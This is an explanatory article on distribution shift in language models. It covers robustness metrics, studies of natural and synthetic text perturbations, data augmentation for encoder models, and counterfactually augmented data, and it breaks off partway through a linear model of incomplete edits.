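# Data augmentation and in-context demonstrations as remedies for distribution shift in language models

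## What is distribution shift, and how is robustness to it measured?

Distribution shift is the difference between the inputs developers used to train or tune a language model and those it receives in use. Researchers call test data in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. Models usually score lower on OOD data, but a robust model maintains its performance. Usage varies, and Kumar and Mishra (2025) complain in their survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, that the lack of a standard definition makes studies hard to compare.

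### The models and the remedies

Suppose a film magazine wants to sort its readers' reviews into positive and negative, a task called sentiment analysis. One review reads, "A moving film with a superb cast."

The magazine could use an encoder-only model, such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa, which reads a whole text at once and either labels it or marks a span in it as the answer to a question. The model has already learned general patterns of language from pretraining on a large body of text, but it needs fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples, before it can do the magazine's job. During fine-tuning, the model predicts a label for each of, say, five thousand old reviews, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct labels more probable.

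A large language model (LLM) generates text and can be given a task through its prompt. The magazine could write "Is this review positive or negative?" and paste in the review. This is called zero-shot use, because the prompt gives instructions but no examples. The magazine could also include a few demonstrations, which are example reviews with their answers, such as "Two hours I will never get back" followed by "negative". Doing a task from demonstrations is called in-context learning (ICL), and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Developers can also fine-tune LLMs, so remedies that change the training data can be applied to both types of model, while demonstrations require a model that works from a prompt.

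Data augmentation is the remedy that changes the training data. The magazine adds altered or generated examples to its five thousand reviews. It might add "A moving film with a suberb cast", still labelled positive, so that the model learns to cope with misspellings. An editor can also make the smallest edit that turns the review from positive to negative, giving "A tedious film with a dreadful cast", and label the result negative. Such examples are called counterfactually augmented data (CAD).

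Both remedies aim to reduce a model's reliance on spurious features, whose link to the label does not hold under shift. Suppose the magazine's readers happen to love documentaries, so most reviews containing the word "documentary" are positive. A model can then raise its training score by treating the word as praise, but this will mislead it on reviews from elsewhere. The word "superb" is a robust feature, because its link to the label holds under shift. In-distribution tests cannot distinguish a model that relies on "documentary" from one that relies on "superb", since both words predict the label there.

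### Kinds of shift

Studies of robustness test different things. The simplest is surface noise, which researchers generate automatically. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) applies nine such perturbations to the written instructions for programming problems. Some change characters (typos, swapped letters, changed capitals), some change words (synonyms, different inflections), and some change whole sentences, for instance by translating them into another language and back. All are meant to leave the correct answer the same.

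Natural edits are changes that people made to a text for their own reasons. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) takes its natural edits from Wikipedia's revision history. An editor may fix a comma or rewrite half a paragraph, and no list of perturbation types fully covers what editors do.

A new domain or writing style is a larger change. If the magazine uses its model on reviews of kitchen goods, some words will be new and some familiar words will have a different meaning. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a toaster. Meanings can also change over time. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. In these cases the link between word and label has changed, which is harder for a model to handle than an unfamiliar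 spelling.

Comparisons between domains can easily mislead, because two datasets usually differ in much besides their subject. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) rebuilt SQuAD, a well-known dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, using New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They followed nearly the same procedure as the original, so that the source text was the main thing that varied. Over 100 models built for the original SQuAD lost on average 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points respectively on F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions on each set as a human baseline, and their scores fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the new passages were not much harder in themselves.

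Finally, researchers build challenge sets to test for a shortcut they already suspect. The standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often learn to answer yes when the two sentences share most of their words. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" share all their words, but neither follows from the other. The challenge set HANS consists of cases built to expose reliance on such cues. For the film magazine, a set of hostile documentary reviews could serve as a challenge set.

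Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested whether success on one out-of-distribution test set carries over to others. They fine-tuned two families of language models on natural language inference data and evaluated them on seven such test sets. After controlling for in-distribution performance, they found no consistent pattern: scores on two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. One large model scored 86.0% on a test set close to its training data but 49.7%, no better than chance, on a set designed around misleading word overlap. A claim that a method "improves robustness" should therefore specify the shift.

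### Attacks and accidents

An attacker chooses the shift based on the model's mistakes, whereas a person who types badly does not. In the scenario that Liu and colleagues describe, the attacker can't access the model's internals but can send it prompts, observe the output and try again with different wording. Suppose a review can be corrupted in twenty equally likely ways, and the model labels it correctly in nineteen of them. Ordinary typists will get the right label 95% of the time, but an attacker who can try all twenty will always find the one that produces the wrong label.

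A model's worst-case and average performance can differ, so it matters which one a study reports. Attacks measure performance close to the worst case, while robustness to accidental shift should be measured by average performance on what users actually write. Many benchmarks fall in between because their designers keep only examples that an earlier model got wrong, or report results for only the most harmful of several perturbations.

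*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Text may differ, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a language model's robustness to typos shows how robust it will be in real-world use.

### Relative degradation

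The most common measure of robustness compares a model's score on clean inputs with its score on shifted ones:

relative degradation = (clean score − shifted score) / clean score

A relative degradation of 0 means no loss, and 1 means total failure. Suppose the film magazine's model labels 90% of clean reviews correctly but only 72% of reviews with typos. Its accuracy has dropped by 18 percentage points, so its relative degradation is 18/90, or 0.2.

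Now the magazine fine-tunes the model again with some augmented data. The new version scores 80% on clean reviews and still 72% on those with typos, so its relative degradation has halved to 8/80, or 10%. But the model is no better at labeling misspelled reviews than before, and it is worse at labeling clean ones. A model that guessed at random would score 50% on both, for a relative degradation of zero. Relative degradation therefore means little without the two scores used to calculate it.

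### Effective robustness

Comparing OOD scores directly has the opposite defect. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test, but mostly because it was more accurate to begin with. We want to know whether a model does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy would suggest.

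It turns out that ordinary accuracy supports a rather precise expectation. If each model is a point on a chart, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical, the points tend to lie along a line. Miller and colleagues found this for their question-answering models. The lines for news, Reddit and Amazon text had slopes of 1.02, 1.19 and 1.36, and in-distribution scores accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in OOD scores. (For accuracies, researchers usually draw the line on a logit scale, which stretches the region near 100%, where a single point may remove half of the remaining errors.)

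Effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues define it, is a model's height above that line:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy that the line predicts from in-distribution accuracy

Suppose ordinary sentiment models that score 80% accuracy on film reviews score 65% on kitchen reviews, and each further point on film reviews adds 1.2 points on kitchen reviews. The magazine collects more film reviews, and its model rises from 80% to 85% on film reviews and from 65% to 71% on kitchen reviews. Its OOD accuracy has risen by six points, but its effective robustness is still zero, because 71% is exactly what the line predicts for a model that scores 85% on film reviews. If it had reached 71% on kitchen reviews while staying at 80% on film reviews, its effective robustness would be six points.

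More training data from the same source seems to produce this same movement along the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites earlier work on image models in which randomly removing training examples changed accuracy but not effective robustness. So when a model trained on augmented data does better on OOD text, the added examples may have taught it something about the shift, or they may simply have made it a better model. Users may not care which, since they get more correct answers either way, but the difference matters for understanding why a method works and where it will work next.

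Effective robustness can also mislead, since it may rise while accuracy falls on both the original and the shifted test. In the study by Taori and colleagues, some image models were trained against attacks, and these averaged 6.7 points above the line on a test with neighbouring video frames. But those built on ResNet-50, a common network, averaged 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than the same network without that training.

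The measure also depends on what counts as in-distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the original version uses a single in-distribution test set, which is awkward for comparing models trained on different data. The problem is greater for language models, which may have been trained on much of the public internet. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) treats SQuAD as in-distribution by convention, even for models that were never trained on it.

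### How large the problem is now

The best models of late 2026 make few mistakes on simple tasks, but they make them inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly on each of four runs, for a total of 16 correct answers, they averaged 86%.

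Rewording does not explain all of that gap. A model that is right 97% of the time on each of four unrelated prompts will get all four right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also found that, across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model answered correctly on some runs and wrongly on others, with no change to the input. In addition, 58% of the prompts include an image; on text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. The prompts are also a hard selection, since at least one earlier model had failed on each. Models do still take shortcuts, however. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, missing the detail that the test's designers had changed.

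Perturbation tests in the stricter sense mostly cover slightly older models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the answers. The most harmful of several word-level changes, which included typos and stray spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, at its minimal reasoning setting, by 9.3. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%. Paraphrases hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5 but lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points. Step-by-step reasoning improved Claude's accuracy much more than its robustness. Its average drop under the worst word-level changes shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

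Small models can lose far more. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), typos in 5% of the words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a knowledge test from 66.7% to 51.0% and GPT-4o mini's from 82.1% to 74.9%, relative drops of 24% and 9%. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text and found that the larger ones kept more of their accuracy under heavy editing, and that keyboard typos did the most damage. High accuracy on clean text is a less reliable sign of robustness than size. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models at recognising what a user wants. The model most accurate on clean text lost almost nine times as much to typos as a newer model of the same size from the same family, while writing everything in lower case did no measurable harm. In *LANTERN* (2026), noise lowered one model's score on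 a reasoning benchmark by nearly 10% but slightly raised the scores of some smaller models, perhaps because their scores were already low.

There is less evidence about new domains, because it is hard to be sure that a domain is new to a model with a vast training set. Boglioni and colleagues checked whether their models had seen the test sets during pretraining, but the results were mostly inconclusive. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses a more laborious method to study how real requests differ across time, place and groups of users. It tunes 81 models on known sets of prompts and then tests them on 57,600 others.

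## Does training on perturbed text make encoder-only models robust?

Augmentation that keeps each example's label, such as adding misspellings to a film review, helps an encoder-only model most when the perturbations in later inputs closely resemble those in its training data. There is weaker evidence that it helps with changes made by human editors, and it improves accuracy on ordinary text only a little when the model has been pretrained on a large amount of text.

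### Turning Wikipedia's edits into a test

Wu and colleagues obtained natural edits of SQuAD's passages by comparing each version of the source Wikipedia articles with the one before it. When an editor had modified a paragraph, they paired the old paragraph with the new one if both were longer than 500 characters. They then replaced each SQuAD passage that matched an old paragraph word for word with its new counterpart, choosing at random if there were several new paragraphs. They kept the questions and reference answers the same.

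An edit can make a question unanswerable, so the researchers kept an edited passage only if it still contained all the reference answers to at least one of its questions. But an edit may change what the passage means and still leave the words of an answer in place. As a further check, people tried to answer 210 questions that at least one model had got right before the edit and wrong after it, and they succeeded on 86%.

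Sixteen encoder-only models, all fine-tuned on SQuAD, lost very little on the edited passages. Their F1 fell by 0.2% to 1.0% in relative terms on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer in the passage, and by 0.4% to 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage does not answer. The overall SQuAD 2.0 figures understate the loss on answerable questions. DistilBERT, a small, compressed version of BERT, lost 2.8% on the answerable questions but gained 1.7% on the unanswerable ones, which is consistent with the edits making it more likely to predict that there was no answer. No model lost more than 3.1% on the answerable questions.

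Synthetic perturbations hurt performance far more than typical Wikipedia edits did. Randomly splitting words in two reduced F1 on SQuAD 1.1 by 28% for DistilBERT and 7% for DeBERTa-large. Automatically paraphrasing the whole passage reduced it by 7% and 5%, respectively.

The type of edit did little to predict which passages would cause mistakes. Corrections of grammar and phrasing were common both in the passages that caused failures and in those that every model handled correctly, and vandalism sometimes helped. The location of the edit mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged for 34.5% of the answerable questions that a model got wrong after the edit, compared with 71.5% of those that all the models still got right.

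Some changes in the models' answers look like luck. One passage on tumours mentioned a virus that causes cervical cancer, and an editor expanded this into a list of six or seven cancers. The question asked for a fourth source of tumour antigens, which neither version of the passage gives. BERT had wrongly answered with the third source, but after this irrelevant edit it correctly classified the question as unanswerable.

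### Choosing the hardest edits

Because a remedy can recover little from a loss of 1%, Wu and colleagues built two smaller challenge sets from edits that made encoder-only models fail. For each pair of neighbouring versions of a paragraph, they treated first the older and then the newer as the original. They counted how many models answered correctly from the "original" but failed on the other version, and kept the order that produced more failures, so the "perturbed" passage is sometimes the older one. They also dropped every question that no model had failed. This left 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 in the first set and 442 from SQuAD 2.0 in the second.

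The losses were now much larger. The six models the researchers later retrained lost 12% to 32% of their F1 on the first set and 16% to 27% on the second. These figures describe the worst edits the researchers could find, so a user should not expect them from ordinary revisions.

Selection explains only part of the difficulty, however. The questions were selected without LLMs, yet GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the first set, and the other LLMs lost between 6% and 17% of their scores. Most of the LLMs tested on the full SQuAD 1.1 set had lost less than 1%. The selected edits must therefore contain something hard for models in general.

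The same researchers later measured the effect of natural editing without selecting for failures. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025), they kept all the edited versions of each passage and sorted them by similarity to the text in each model's training data. The accuracy of the eight LLMs they tested generally fell as the passages drifted further from the training text, while human accuracy showed no consistent decline. One model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71.1% for the most similar passages to 12.5% for the least similar. The 12.5% is far below chance, partly because the researchers had removed every question that the model could answer without the passage. Still, the trend suggests that losses on the full SQuAD sets were small partly because those sets replace each passage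 with a version only one edit away.

### Retraining on the edits

To teach models to cope with such edits, Wu and colleagues ran the same pipeline on the 392 articles behind SQuAD's training data. This gave them 5,262 edited passages with 22,033 questions for SQuAD 1.1, and 5,311 passages with 32,993 questions for SQuAD 2.0. They added these to the original training data and retrained six models. On the first challenge set, F1 changed as follows:

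| Model | Clean, before → after | Edited, before → after | Relative degradation, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.45 → 63.44 | 47.60 → 51.87 | 32.4% → 18.2% |
| BERT-large | 83.66 → 80.14 | 70.23 → 67.50 | 16.1% → 15.8% |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.20 → 86.60 | 74.77 → 76.05 | 15.2% → 12.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.21 → 87.15 | 79.47 → 76.53 | 11.9% → 12.2% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.64 → 90.93 | 78.77 → 81.07 | 12.1% → 10.8% |
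| DeBERTa-large | 92.50 → 91.84 | 78.48 → 81.53 | 15.2% → 11.2% |

DistilBERT's relative degradation nearly halved, seemingly the best result, mainly because its clean score fell. The gap between its clean and edited scores shrank by 11.3 points, from 22.9 to 11.6, with 7.0 points coming from the lower clean score and 4.3 from better answers on edited passages. If DistilBERT had made the same gain on edited passages and kept its clean score, its relative degradation would have been 26%.

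DeBERTa-large's improvement is more useful. Its gap shrank by only 3.7 points, but 3.1 of them came from a higher score on edited passages and 0.7 from a lower clean score. A user who expects a mix of clean and edited text would probably want the retrained DeBERTa-large, but would want the retrained DistilBERT only if most of the text resembled the challenge set.

Two of the six models got worse on edited passages, which the training was meant to help with. RoBERTa-large lost about three points on both clean and edited passages. BERT-large also lost on both, but its clean score fell by more, so its relative degradation fell slightly and it appears more robust by that measure alone.

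All these differences come from 234 questions. If only answers that exactly match a reference answer count as right, DeBERTa-large got eight more edited questions right after retraining and RoBERTa-large got seven fewer. DistilBERT got six more edited questions right and 17 fewer clean ones. The second challenge set is larger and its results are more consistent. All six models gained between 1.5 and 4.5 points on edited passages, and five lost up to 3.7 points on clean ones.

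The researchers also tried thirteen synthetic perturbations in place of the natural edits. Five changed characters, for example by inserting random letters or imitating the mistakes of scanning software. Eight changed words by deleting, splitting, swapping or inserting them, or by substituting synonyms. They retrained DeBERTa-large and the five other models on each perturbation separately. Training on synthetic perturbations generally helped with the natural edits too, sometimes more than training on natural edits did.

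### Would any retraining have helped?

These gains are hard to interpret because of how the challenge questions were chosen. Fine-tuning involves chance, since some of the model's initial weights are random and so is the order of the training examples. Suppose there are 100 questions that a model gets right in half of all training runs. After one run, we collect the 50 or so that it got wrong. If we repeat the training on the same data, the model will get about 25 of those right, although it has learned nothing new.

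*Beat the AI* (2020) measured this effect in a related setting. Annotators wrote reading-comprehension questions, and the researchers kept only those that a particular model answered wrongly, so that model scored zero on them. They then retrained the same kind of model on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The retrained models answered some of the questions correctly, and the researchers concluded that retraining alone can recover part of the score.

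For their challenge sets, Wu and colleagues chose questions that some model had answered correctly on the clean passage and incorrectly on the edited one. Simple retraining should therefore tend to lower clean scores and raise edited ones. On average, the six models lost 2.4 points on clean passages and gained 0.9 on edited ones in the first set, and lost 1.4 and gained 2.8 in the second.

The effect should be weaker here than in *Beat the AI*, because a question was included if just one of sixteen models failed it. DeBERTa-large had already answered 172 of the 234 edited questions correctly before retraining, so it could gain by chance only on the other 62. DistilBERT had failed many more. Wu and colleagues observe that retraining generally helped DistilBERT most and larger models less, which they link to size and architecture. But a weak model probably also accounted for more of the failures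 used to select the questions, so it would have more to regain by chance.

To test whether the edits themselves taught the models something, the researchers could retrain each model on the original data with a new random seed, and again with 22,033 extra questions about unedited passages. Any gain from the edited passages beyond the gains from these two controls would be evidence that the edits helped. Wu and colleagues compare each retrained model only with the same model before retraining. This omission is more serious because training on random changes to letters and words sometimes works better than training on natural edits, even when the test is on natural edits. That result is odd if the models improve by learning to handle natural edits. It is less odd if part of the gain comes from retraining itself, although random changes might also teach models to tolerate changes more generally.

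The published version of the study, *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2026), reports the same encoder results and before-and-after comparison. It does not train any LLMs on perturbed text, but it tests twelve of them with two SQuAD examples as demonstrations, each including both the original and the edited passage. With these demonstrations, only two of the twelve LLMs scored higher than they had zero-shot on the edited passages of the first challenge set, and four did on the second.

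The new version also revises some estimates of how much natural edits harm LLM performance. On DROP, a benchmark that requires arithmetic and other reasoning over a passage, the preprint reported an average loss of 22%. In the published version, no model loses more than 10%, and two gain slightly.

### Typos in translation

Earlier experiments on translation avoid the selection problem, because the researchers tested their models on every sentence in the test set. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017), the natural noise was real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. The researchers replaced every word that had a recorded misspelling, about 40% of the words in the French and German test texts. They also created four kinds of synthetic noise: swapping two neighbouring letters, scrambling the middle of a word,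 scrambling the whole word, and replacing a letter with one from an adjacent key.

One of their models translated French into English. After training on clean text, it scored 42.5 BLEU on clean sentences and 17.4 on sentences with real misspellings. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on any one kind of synthetic noise left the score on real misspellings between 16.4 and 18.2. Training on one kind of synthetic noise did not reliably help with other synthetic kinds either. The model trained on keyboard typos scored 38.9 on keyboard typos but only 10.6 on swapped letters, no better than the model trained on clean text. Training on words with all their letters scrambled helped with the two milder kinds of scrambling, but not with keyboard typos.

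Training on real misspellings raised the score on misspelled text to 36.0 but lowered the score on clean text from 42.5 to 28.8. Training on a mixture of scrambled words, keyboard typos and real misspellings was a better compromise, with 37.0 on clean text and 31.8 on misspelled text. The results on misspelled text somewhat overstate robustness, because the training and test misspellings came from the same lists and some of the same errors appeared in both.

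Belinkov and Bisk then examined about 40 of the German misspellings to see why synthetic noise had failed. About a third were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out a letter. None of their four kinds of synthetic noise was designed to produce either kind of error.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) tested whether better-chosen noise would work. They left 60% of the words in the training text clean and divided the rest equally among four random errors: deleting, inserting, substituting or swapping characters. They drew new errors on each pass through the data. On German text with as many real misspellings as possible, their model's score rose from 12.5 to 23.3 BLEU, and it lost only 0.7 on clean text. Scores on misspelled text also rose from 11.5 to 19.4 for French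 and from 16.6 to 18.9 for Czech.

When Karpukhin and colleagues removed deletion from the German noise mixture, 8.4 of the 10.9 points of improvement disappeared. Training with substitution alone made the model slightly worse than training without noise. The importance of deletion fits the earlier analysis of German misspellings, since missing letters were common in real text but absent from the older synthetic noise. The researchers also suggest a more general mechanism, in which deletions and insertions change the distances between letters, so the model has to become less sensitive to each letter's position.

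The benefit depends on how noisy the text is. The model gained 10.9 points when 39% of the German words had real misspellings, but only 0.2 when 2.4% did, which is closer to careful writing. The benefit also didn't carry over to Reddit posts, where French-to-English scores rose from 23.6 to 24.1 and English-to-French scores fell from 21.1 to 20.6. Deleting random letters does little to prepare a model for the slang, new names, emoticons and shortened words that Reddit users write, and misspellings are not especially common there.

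### Why the results differ

Wu and colleagues say that their result for synthetic perturbations conflicts with Belinkov and Bisk's, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that the results may not conflict.

Belinkov and Bisk replaced the whole training set with a noisy version, while the SQuAD models were trained on the original data plus perturbed examples. Keeping the original data probably helped preserve accuracy on clean text. The SQuAD experiments also used a wider range of perturbations, including deleted and inserted words. Finally, the encoder-only models were pretrained, whereas the French translation model had learned from only 235,000 sentence pairs.

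The tasks also differ, because a translation model has to deal with every misspelled word, while a question-answering model can ignore most of a passage as long as it finds the answer. Finally, "natural" meant isolated misspellings in one study and any change an editor might make to a paragraph in the other.

None of these differences removes the doubt about the challenge sets. Until someone runs the missing control, the translation experiments are better evidence on whether synthetic noise prepares a model for natural noise. They suggest that it can, provided the synthetic errors include the kinds people make.

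That condition is hard to meet for edits more complex than typos. *FLUKE* (2026), a framework for testing models against many kinds of linguistic change, found that models were more brittle under changes of syntax or style, and especially under negation, than under corruptions such as flipped letters. Typos are easy to generate in bulk, but a model that has learned to tolerate them may still fail when an editor rewrites a sentence.

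### Ordinary accuracy

Augmentation could also help indirectly, by making the model better at its task in general. In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (another pretrained model of similar size). They used two popular methods that require no knowledge of the task. The first randomly replaces words with synonyms and swaps, inserts or deletes words. The second is back-translation, for which they translated sentences into German and back to get paraphrases.

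The researchers compared models with and without augmentation on six datasets for sentiment, natural language inference and other tasks, using from 500 to several thousand training examples. For each dataset and training size, they tried 30 settings, trained the best one with 20 random seeds, and averaged the test scores of the ten runs that did best on validation data. Each of the two augmentation methods got as many trials as the model without augmentation, and the researchers reported the better method, so augmentation had twice as many chances to succeed.

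Augmentation still achieved little. With 500 training examples, BERT gained 1.1 points of accuracy on average, XLNet gained 0.6 and RoBERTa lost 0.1. With all the training data, the changes were +0.6, −0.01 and +0.03 points, respectively. In 28% of the comparisons for RoBERTa, the model without augmentation was significantly better. In earlier work that the researchers cite, older networks without pretraining had gained between 2.1 and 3.8 points from random word edits at 500 examples.

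The exception was BERT on natural language inference, where augmentation improved accuracy by more than 2% in relative terms. Longpre and colleagues speculate that word edits and paraphrases may weaken shortcuts in that dataset, such as treating the word "not" as a sign of contradiction. That would mean augmentation reduced reliance on a spurious feature, but they did not test this explanation. They suspect that pretraining already provides most of the variety in wording that these methods add.

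These tests used in-distribution data, so they don't show that augmentation fails under shift. But random edits and back-translation barely raised RoBERTa's accuracy, so if they help such a model under shift, it must be learning something from them about the shift itself. Longpre and colleagues thought augmentation might help in new domains, but only those that the pretraining data had covered poorly. They cite earlier work in which back-translation did not help question-answering models generalise.

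### Newer encoders

BERT, RoBERTa and the first DeBERTa are now old models, and their successors have had little comparable testing. The clearest recent gains come from generated examples rather than perturbed ones. *ToxiGAN* (2026) uses an LLM to guide the generation of toxic sentences, which are then added to the training data for toxicity classifiers. This raised ModernBERT's F1 score from 77.8 to 79.0 and DeBERTa-v3's from 78.6 to 80.2, averaged over the classes and over five training runs. Newer encoders can evidently still benefit from added data, but the training and test examples came from the same dataset. The gains are therefore in performance on data like the training set, and may not hold under distribution shift.

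A detector of AI-generated text provides a more direct test of how much training on perturbed text helps. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) trained DeBERTa on RAID, a benchmark that includes disguised texts, such as ones with letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets. Increasing the training set from 1.55 million to 9.38 million examples exposed the model to about six times as much disguised text. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, the share of AI-written texts it caught on RAID's hidden test rose by about half a percentage point to 97.1%. Performance on other datasets fell by several points.

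The larger training set contained more of every kind of RAID text, including clean text, so the perturbations may not have caused that loss. But the result shows that a detector can keep improving on a benchmark's perturbations while getting worse on text from other sources.

The same experiments show how hard it is to notice such a problem before deployment. Trained on the same data, RoBERTa-large scored nine points higher than BERT-large on the researchers' own validation examples but nineteen points lower on the hidden test.

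## Do edits that change the correct answer teach a model what matters?

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) can teach a model to use the features that editors change, but it can also teach the model to ignore equally useful features that editors leave unchanged. In sentiment analysis, CAD has often improved accuracy on text from new domains. In natural language inference, it has mostly helped pretrained models no more than the same number of ordinary examples.

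### How people make counterfactuals

The hypothesis "Two cooks are chopping vegetables" follows from the premise "Two cooks are chopping onions in a kitchen", so the label is entailment. An editor who changes "chopping" to "frying" in the hypothesis changes the label to contradiction. Adding "for a soup" instead makes it neutral, because the onions in the premise could be for another dish. The rest of the pair stays the same, including any spurious features. If most hypotheses about cooks in the training data are entailed, the edited copies weaken the link between "cooks" and entailment by pairing the word with the other labels.

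Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowd workers to make such edits to film reviews from IMDb and to examples from SNLI, a large inference dataset about everyday scenes. For each SNLI example, workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, and separately did the same with the premise. Three other workers checked each revised pair. This produced about 1,700 training reviews, each with one revised version, and about 1,700 inference examples, each with four. Workers spent four or five minutes on each revision, and the collection cost $10,778 in total.

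### The case for CAD

A simple linear classifier trained on the original reviews scored 80.0% on original reviews but 51.0% on revised ones, which is about chance. It had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of complaint. Editors had no reason to change such words, so in the combined data the words appeared with both labels and no longer predicted either. BERT relied less on these cues, and its accuracy fell only from 87.4% on original reviews to 82.2% on revised ones.

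Kaushik and colleagues then compared two training sets of 3,400 reviews each, one half original and half revised, the other entirely original. BERT trained on the mixed set scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on Twitter posts and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3% when trained only on original reviews. Its in-distribution accuracy, measured on original film reviews, was 1.7 points lower, so a general improvement in performance can't explain the out-of-distribution gains.

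The inference results also looked promising. Trained on all 8,300 original and revised examples, BERT scored 64.6% on pairs with revised premises. It scored 44.6% when trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples, and only 54.3% when trained on 500,000. Training on the original and revised examples lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples by about four points.

Revised premises also weakened a known shortcut. The wording of SNLI's human-written hypotheses contains clues to the label, so a model trained on the full dataset without the premises could reach 69.0% accuracy. Trained on 8,300 ordinary examples, it reached 60.2%, but with the 8,300 original and revised examples it reached only 44.0%. The same hypothesis now appeared with several premises and different labels, so its wording was a much weaker clue.

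But the same editing process produced both the revised training pairs and the revised test pairs, so a model could do well on the test pairs by learning which words these workers tended to change. For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues did not test on data from another source.

### The same amount of ordinary data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 original and revised examples, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on only the 1,700 originals that the editors had revised. They drew the ordinary examples five times to check that the result did not depend on one sample. They then evaluated the models on MNLI, an inference dataset with text from ten sources, several of them quite unlike SNLI's descriptions of scenes.

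CAD did better than the 1,700 originals but no better than an equally large set of ordinary examples. The edited examples were therefore useful as extra data, but there was no sign that the editing itself helped. Huang and colleagues cite a similar result for reading comprehension, along with evidence that crowd workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one. If so, CAD is also no cheaper to collect.

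A drawback of minimal edits is that they repeat most of the text. The CAD set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set and 21,500 in the originals. Huang and colleagues suggest that CAD's greater variety of wording may explain why it beat the originals. If so, an ordinary example helps more than an edited one in this respect, and CAD has to make up the difference by breaking spurious links.

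### A linear model of incomplete edits

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a more specific explanation. In their simplified model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has robust features x_r and spurious features x_s:

x_r = y μ_r + noise

x_s = y μ_s + noise

The vectors μ_r and μ_s measure how strongly each feature is linked to the label. A linear model predicts y from a weighted sum of the features, with weights that minimise the squared error on unlimited training data. Both kinds of feature predict the label during training, so both get weight. At test time the spurious features become unrelated to the label, and the weight on them only adds noise.

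Suppose an editor changes all the robust features to typical values for the opposite label and leaves the spurious ones alone. Each value of x_s then appears once with y and once with −y, so its correlation with the label is zero and the linear model gives it no weight. The weights on the robust features are exactly those of an ideal model that ignores x_s. The main attraction of CAD is that this works even if nobody knows what the spurious features are.

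But if the editor changes only some of the robust features, the linear model gives the unedited ones no weight, because they appear once with each label, just as the spurious ones do. If editors always change the verb in "Two cooks are chopping vegetables", the word "two" appears equally often with both labels. A model trained on these pairs can learn that numbers don't matter, and then accept "Three cooks are chopping vegetables".

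To compare this loss with the benefit of ignoring spurious features, Joshi and He assume that the noise has variance 1 and that μ_r and μ_s each have length 1. They define a model's error as the average squared difference at test time between its output and the ideal model's. Because μ_r has length 1, the squared length of its edited part, written a, is the edited features' share of the squared robust signal.

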